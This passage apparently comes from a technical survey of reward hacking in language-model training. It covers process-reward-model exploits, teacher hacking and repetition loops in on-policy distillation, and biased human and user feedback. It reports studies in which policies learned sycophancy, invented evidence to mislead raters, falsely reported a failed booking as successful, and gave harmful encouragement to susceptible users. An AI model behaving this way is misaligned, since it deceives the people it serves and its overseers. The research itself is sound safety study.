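If attacks tend to look alike, designers can search for varied ones. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, built an archive with 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes. The edits include extra verification steps, more authoritative language and a changed final number. Each search edits a correct solution so that its final answer is wrong, and the edit is an exploit if the process reward model's score rises.

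Each cell keeps the edit that raised the score the most. The search repeatedly picks an occupied cell, changes the kind or size of its edit, and stores the result if it raises the score more than the edit already in the new cell.

On 107 grade-school mathematics problems, the search found 44 exploits of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when the overall score was the average over steps. They occupied ten cells, and the largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the overall score was the lowest step score, the search found only one exploit. On this small grid, two simpler methods, random edits and an exhaustive check of every cell, each found exploits in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for the archive method.

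Repairing the PRM by training it further on the exploits made it harder to exploit. In a separate experiment with 54 held-out problems, a new search succeeded on eight problems before the repair and on two to four afterwards. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Exploits from random edits worked just as well for the repair, while training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. The study measured exploitation through edited solutions and did not train a policy against the repaired PRM.

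It is tempting to treat the share of repaired cells as a measure of safety. Let ρ be that share, ε the largest gain still possible in the repaired cells and U the largest gain in the others. If the repair doesn't make any other cell worse, the average of the cells' largest gains is at most

ρε + (1 − ρ)U

but the worst gain is the larger of ε and U, whatever the value of ρ. Shihab and Afrin demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew the severity of every exploit. They set the severity of each cell that the search had reached to 0.0167 and left the rest alone.

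| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 100% | 0.017 |

With 96% of the cells repaired, the average severity is at most 0.041, but the worst is fifteen times higher. Training favours whatever earns the most proxy reward, so a policy may well end up in the worst remaining cell. The average is therefore not the right measure, as it would be if exploits occurred at random.

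Even a full archive would not rule out further exploits. The search stores the worst edit it has found in each cell, and a more harmful one may exist in the same cell. The grid also leaves out every kind of edit that its designers didn't think of.

A worst-case guarantee requires information about distance. If the gain changes by at most L per unit of distance between two exploits, and every possible exploit lies within distance r of one that designers have checked, then no remaining gain exceeds ε + Lr. Nobody knows L or r for the space of all possible solutions. As an illustration, Shihab and Afrin used rough estimates from their own archive and got a bound of 0.48 whether they counted 5 cells as checked or 20. The bound fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25, because until then at least one kind of edit had no checked example.

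## Scoring every token of a model's own output with a teacher model

Human labels are expensive, so designers have to choose which behaviour to label. A language model judge can label all of it. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token. The scores are as dense as possible, and they continue to cover the student's behaviour as training changes it. If density and coverage together were enough to prevent exploitation, this method should prevent it.

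### Learning from an expert's corrections

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why even a close copy can fail. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and an episode has T steps. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode is then up to about Tε. After the first mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never reached, such as driving halfway off the road, and may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If each step costs at most 1, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

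Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes which states the expert labels:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

If a policy errs at rate ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the bound is 0.2, compared with 10 for plain imitation.

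Both methods give the learner an expert action at every step, so the improvement comes from coverage, not density. It also depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even a perfect driver can't recover, so u is close to T and the guarantee is no better than before. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) extends the argument to experts whose feedback is noisy, and likewise recommends matching the expert on text that the learner has begun.

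### A score for every token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) credits DAgger as an inspiration and classifies training methods by whose text they use and how dense the signal is.

| | One score per answer | A signal at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Text from another source | (not listed) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| The student's own text | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |

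The Lab compares supervised fine-tuning to watching a grandmaster play, which shows a novice excellent moves in positions the novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and learning only who won. The empty cell corresponds to the setting of Jia and colleagues' theorem, where the learner has a fixed set of episodes and the total reward for each.

The training loss is the reverse KL divergence at each token:

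KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = E[ log π_student(x_{t+1} | x_{1..t}) − log π_teacher(x_{t+1} | x_{1..t}) ]

where the average runs over text x that the student writes. A token's reward is the term in brackets with its sign reversed. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.4, the reward is about +0.7. The teacher can score a whole answer in a single pass. The Lab gives each token credit only for its own reward, ignoring its effect on later ones.

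The method takes little compute. The Lab quotes results from Qwen3's developers, who took a model already trained on a teacher's written answers and trained it further in two ways.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, the Lab raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on the same competition in about 150 updates, using about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The Lab estimates that supervised fine-tuning would need 9 times as much computing to reach 70%, or 30 times as much if the computing the teacher uses to write the training answers is included. A further experiment isolates the effect of density better. The Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy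 of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates than the reinforcement learning had taken.

These figures measure how much computing it takes to reach a given accuracy on problems with known answers, not whether a student can raise its score by behaving badly.

### Is the reward unhackable?

The Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means "a high probability of desirable behavior from the teacher model's point of view".

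The teacher's scores are feedback on exactly what designers want if they want a copy of the teacher, but if they want correct answers, the teacher is another frozen proxy. A student can then get closer to the teacher while getting further from the truth. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models. A 3-billion-parameter oracle stood in for the truth, an 800-million-parameter teacher learned from a limited set of the oracle's answers, and a 250-million-parameter student learned from the teacher.

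When the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of the teacher's summaries, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. One to three passes over this set did no harm. The rise also did not happen when either the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for each pass. Using a fifth of the prompts, with five summaries for each, made the problem worse, although the distance to the teacher hardly changed. The student received the teacher's full next-token probabilities at every token in all of these runs, so the differences can't come from density. They are good evidence that coverage matters, but not that the text must come from the student, as in DAgger, because new summaries from the teacher worked as well.

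Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found less support for the claim in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They trained students only on the students' own answers and compared two teacher-student pairs on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. In the first pair, the teacher was a version of the student that had received further reinforcement learning. In the second, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model without any instruction training.

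| Model | Accuracy | Answers at the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| First student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| First student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Second teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Second student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Second student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student ended up writing almost nothing but overlong text, which its teacher hardly ever does. The training curves did not show this, since the loss and average reward converged as smoothly as in the first pair. The student's accuracy rose by about five points, so true reward did not fall by that measure. But the same student reached a higher accuracy when Cui and colleagues kept the overlong answers out of training, so the overlong writing had limited the gain.

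### How a teacher can favour text it would rarely write

The scores could be misleading even before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained students' answers by the teacher's average reward per token. In the first pair, answers with higher rewards were shorter and more often correct. In the second, the answers with the highest rewards were the longest and most repetitive, and they were almost never correct. One answer to a question about the length of a walk repeated "T 10" 2,043 times.

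A teacher can give such text a high score because it predicts each token from the tokens before it. The teacher would be very unlikely to start repeating "T 10", but once the text contains a long run of "T 10", it gives another "T 10" a probability close to 1. The student gives it nearly the same probability, so the penalty disappears.

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Repeating a phrase sixteen times reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. Given the beginning of a student's loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% over training.

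Averaging the rewards over each answer, as Cui and colleagues did, makes the problem worse. Suppose an ordinary attempt has 1,000 tokens with an average reward of −0.1. A looping answer begins with 20 strange tokens that earn −1 each and continues with 8,000 repeated tokens that earn −0.0004 each, the same size as the median divergence Yu and colleagues found in one loop. Its rewards add up to −23.2, but their average is only about −0.003. Training makes both kinds of answer less likely, but the average penalty on the ordinary attempt is about 35 times as large, so loops take up a growing share of what the student writes. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same incentive as length exploitation, in which padding an answer brings its average penalty closer to zero. In its experiments, the average reward kept climbing while accuracy collapsed.

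The Lab's claim is correct in the limiting case where the KL divergence over whole answers is zero, because the student then gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. A low divergence per token is a much weaker condition. If a student loops in 38% of its answers and its teacher in 0.1%, the divergence over whole answers must be at least about 2 nats. Spread over 8,192 tokens, the length limit in the second pair's training, that is only 0.00024 nats per token.

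Each repeated token in a loop gets its high score immediately, so ignoring later rewards doesn't prevent this exploit. MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits for the same reason.

### Keeping bad answers out of training

Cui and colleagues tried two remedies on the second pair. The first was masking, which excludes from the update any answer that reaches the length limit. Masking raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems by 3.08 percentage points, from 10.16% to 13.24%, even though only about a tenth of the answers remained in the update. With two larger teachers, it raised accuracy by 0.51 and 2.58 points.

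Masking is a small piece of human feedback, like Rahman and colleagues' rule against replies with more than one answer, and it covers only the behaviour its designers anticipated. For example, a length rule would not catch one of the untrained student's answers, which repeated a meaningless string more than 2,000 times but stopped at 6,465 tokens.

The second remedy was to start from a version of the student already trained on the teacher's answers. This student rarely produced loops, so training had few to reinforce. It never collapsed, and its accuracy reached 16.38%. Part of this advantage probably comes from starting with a better student.

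Neither remedy teaches the student much about good tokens that it rarely writes, because the teacher scores only the tokens that the student samples. If the student gives a token probability q and the teacher gives it p, the token's average contribution to training is proportional to q · log(p/q), which approaches zero as q does. Yu and colleagues found that the most underused of these tokens had a median probability of 0.0002. Their remedy directly raises the probability of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, whether or not the student sampled them. It also limits the largest penalties. In the setting with the greatest mismatch, accuracy rose from a baseline of 6.9% to about 20%, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

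The same gap exists for whole solutions. Cui and colleagues found no problem that a successfully trained student could solve but the original student could not, given up to 1,024 attempts. They searched harder for the original student's solutions, so the two models' totals are not comparable. But the result fits the view that distillation makes good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

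### When a stronger teacher does not help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how much it will improve a student. They trained the student from Cui and colleagues' first pair with two teachers. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while a 7-billion-parameter teacher with slightly better scores produced no improvement.

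They then used the 7-billion-parameter model to teach the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been the successful teacher. This new student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning, even though its teacher scored slightly higher. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation works when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has learned something that the student's training did not include.

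The unsuccessful teacher was no worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Li and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher average reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one 73% of the time with the teacher that worked and 75% of the time with the one that failed. They suspect that the larger teacher's token scores pull the student in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

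Two other studies suggest that an improvement in the student's accuracy is weak evidence that the teacher judges its answers reliably. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with additional training improved its student even on problems the teacher could not solve, while a teacher made with the same recipe as the student failed to help even when it could solve every problem. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026), students improved about as fast when they trained only on answers for which the teacher's signals were noisy.

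### The value of scores later in an answer

Dense scores are also less useful than you would expect from their number. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) saved 64 of a student's answers to one problem and trained on only the first part of each, varying its length from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Training on more than the first 1,024 tokens added little accuracy.

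To find out why, they divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. Training on any one block closed about 92% of the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities in that block, and 46.5 to 70.4% of the gap in the untrained blocks. The student can therefore learn from later scores, but they largely repeat earlier ones. Yao and colleagues used this redundancy to save computing by varying the length limit at random from one update to the next. On mathematics, this gave slightly higher accuracy than standard distillation with about 45% of the computing.

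Coverage also grows quickly, at least when measured by counting states. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) groups states by the teacher's internal representation of them. Repeated answers to a single prompt reached 71.5% of the groups that training on the full dataset reached. This measures how many groups the teacher scored, but not whether its scores were right.

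There is evidence that the teacher's scores become less reliable in long answers. Li and colleagues trained the successful pair with six length limits. Limits of about 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the longest runs, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its answers, then progressively closer to the beginning. Yao and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they measured agreement with the teacher, which can be almost perfect even when an answer is stuck in a loop.

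Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, trace the unreliability to text that is common for the student but rare for the teacher. Some of the errors they found are unrelated to reasoning. For example, if the two models split a formatting marker into different tokens, the teacher penalises the student for a correct marker. Excluding such tokens raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 40.7%. Ordinary mistakes seem to cause less trouble, since *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's guidance is more reliable on a student's incorrect answers than on correct ones.

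On-policy distillation therefore solves the student's coverage problem, since every state the student visits gets a label. But the student can produce text that was rare in the teacher's own training, where the teacher's labels may be less reliable. DAgger has the same weakness, because its guarantee is only useful if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting off student answers of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and having the teacher finish them. After 1,000 of the student's tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points higher. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer beginning leaves less of the answer to change. Even so, after 16,000 tokens the teacher is still scoring every token of an answer that it could hardly finish better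 than the student.

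## Feedback that is wrong where it is given

If a student model repeats itself in a loop and the teacher model scores each new token highly, the feedback is wrong even though it comes at every step and in exactly the states the student visits. Human judges can make the same kind of mistake. The guarantees from learning theory don't cover such mistakes because they assume that labels are right on average.

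### Bias and random error

Let J₁ and J₂ be the average true rewards of two policies, and let B₁ and B₂ be the judge's bias on each, which is the average label minus the true reward. With enough labels on both policies, a reward model that fits them well converges on J + B. Training then prefers policy 1 to policy 2 whenever

J₁ + B₁ > J₂ + B₂

The number of labels doesn't appear in this condition. Random errors don't appear either, because they average out.

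In the three-route example, suppose judges overrate the loophole by 0.9 because its results look finished. The honest route is still worth 0.8 and the loophole 0, and each label has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the chance that the loophole gets the higher average label.

| Labels per route | Unbiased judges | Judges who overrate the loophole by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
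| 1 | 13% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 67% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 92% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | more than 99.99% |

Learning can survive many random errors in feedback. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes a simulation in which a teacher marked every action right or wrong, with some marks wrong at random. Learning still converged completely as long as fewer than half the marks were wrong. A judge who is wrong only 2% of the time can do more damage if those errors all fall on the same loophole.

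Because training favours whatever is overrated, it can also amplify a bias.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how wrong feedback affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores, which removes the usual problems of coverage. The gap between the reward model's scores for agreeing and correcting answers then equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.4. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, training with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A policy that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 94% of the time.

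To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues tested factual prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from raters and how much from the reward models' errors.

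### Ratings from users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

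Poor coverage may have contributed, since ratings of older versions are limited evidence about a new one. But a small group of users tried the new version before its release and liked it. More such ratings would have supported the same mistake. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and based its decision on the users' response. The Decoder reports that this version won the comparison because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

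An experiment at Meta separates bias from poor coverage more clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million chatbot messages to predict whether a user would react with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They then trained three versions on this score together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on the score, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

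| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the largest weight learned to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn.

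Real users gave the new behaviour more hearts, as the reward model had predicted. This suggests that the main problem was using hearts as a measure of quality, rather than coverage. If coverage had been the main problem, the reward model's score would have risen without a matching rise in hearts. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, though, so the 16% fall may partly reflect that model's errors.

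### Raters who approve wrong answers

In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the bias directly on tasks with known answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general chat preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

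They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
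| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was an increase in B. The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

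The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote, while the wrong programs they wrote before training typically failed the first test.

These raters were judging the policy's current behaviour, as in the retraining loop. If designers had used their judgments for another round, about two-thirds of the wrong answers to the reading questions would have entered the data as correct. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that when the policy determines which answers people compare, the loop can amplify a judge's quirks.

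### A bias in a few users

A judge can be biased in only a few states and still change what the policy does there. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. The main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and repeated training made well-rated behaviour more likely.

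In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the policy learned to give it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

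An invented example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 0.9 and sound advice 0.5, while everyone else rates encouragement 0.1 and sound advice 0.8. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.794, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.116. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice earns 0.802, a gain of 0.008 that would be hard to notice in an average. The bias inequality applies separately to each kind of user the policy can recognise.

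Filtering the training data with a second judge helped only partly. When GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking policy stopped falsely reporting success but began talking users out of booking, which the second judge often missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly showed little change, and no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

These results are limited evidence about real users, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour. But real users can also give high ratings to potentially harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, the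 flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, so the study could not show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

The trained policy does not necessarily acquire all of that bias. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to select replies did not much change the share that were disempowering.

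### When steps are easier to judge

The judges in these studies often lacked information, such as the booking error or a bug that their tests missed. Others rated a reply before its consequences appeared, or liked it for something other than its quality. Shapira and colleagues add that a rater may share the user's false belief, and suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Step labels help only if they change one of these conditions.

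In the booking example, a judge who read the error message and then the policy's next reply would recognise the lie immediately. But a user who rated every message without seeing the error would be fooled as easily as one who gave a single rating at the end. The judge would do better because they saw the error. Step-by-step review makes it easier to show judges such evidence but does not guarantee that they see it.

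Step review might also have helped the readers in Wen and colleagues' study. Checking each quotation against the passage would expose invented quotations, but not real ones taken out of context. The readers judged only whole answers, so the study did not test whether people giving finer-grained feedback would be harder to mislead.

Some steps are harder to judge than outcomes. A judge who marked AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played would probably have called it a mistake, while the result of the game had no such bias. A constant bias of 0.05 per step also adds up to 5 over 100 steps, ten times as much as independent errors of that size typically do. The bias cancels when comparing two policies that have the same bias on every step, but not if one of them can increase it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that process reward models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the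 same, so a policy could raise its score a little on every step by writing more.

### How coverage can expose a bias

Wider coverage can produce cases where judges contradict themselves. If one user believes the answer to a factual question is A, another believes it is B, and only one can be right, a judge who prefers the reply that agrees with the user in both conversations must be wrong at least once. Designers can see this without knowing the answer, but only if someone compares the two cases. A reward model trained on both labels can fit them perfectly by learning to reward agreement.

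A later check can reveal a bias that the first judgement missed, but only if the judge has since learned what went wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' data, ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's words or judgements instead of their own. Expressions of regret often helped to identify these cases, so the low ratings are unsurprising. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, and most of them expressed no regret.

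The GPT-4o release exposed within days what the smaller test had missed. The larger number of conversations probably explains only part of this, because the release also drew public criticism from people who were doing more than rating their own chats.

Designers can estimate the bias B by getting a slower, more reliable judgement on some of the labelled episodes and averaging the differences between the two judgements. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, four checks on the loophole give a standard error of 0.25, which is enough to detect a bias of 0.9. Detecting a bias of 0.05 at two standard errors takes about 400 checks.

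Correcting the bias is harder than detecting it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. The penalty needs a program that detects agreement, and they warn that a policy could exploit the program's errors too. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies the related problem of inferring rewards from people's actions. It proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the reward error consistently fell as the model of the person improved.

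The reliable checks need good coverage too. In Williams and colleagues' setting where 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. The checks also have to be repeated as the policy changes. Designers who measured the reliability of Wen and colleagues' raters only before training would have badly overestimated how reliable the raters were afterwards.
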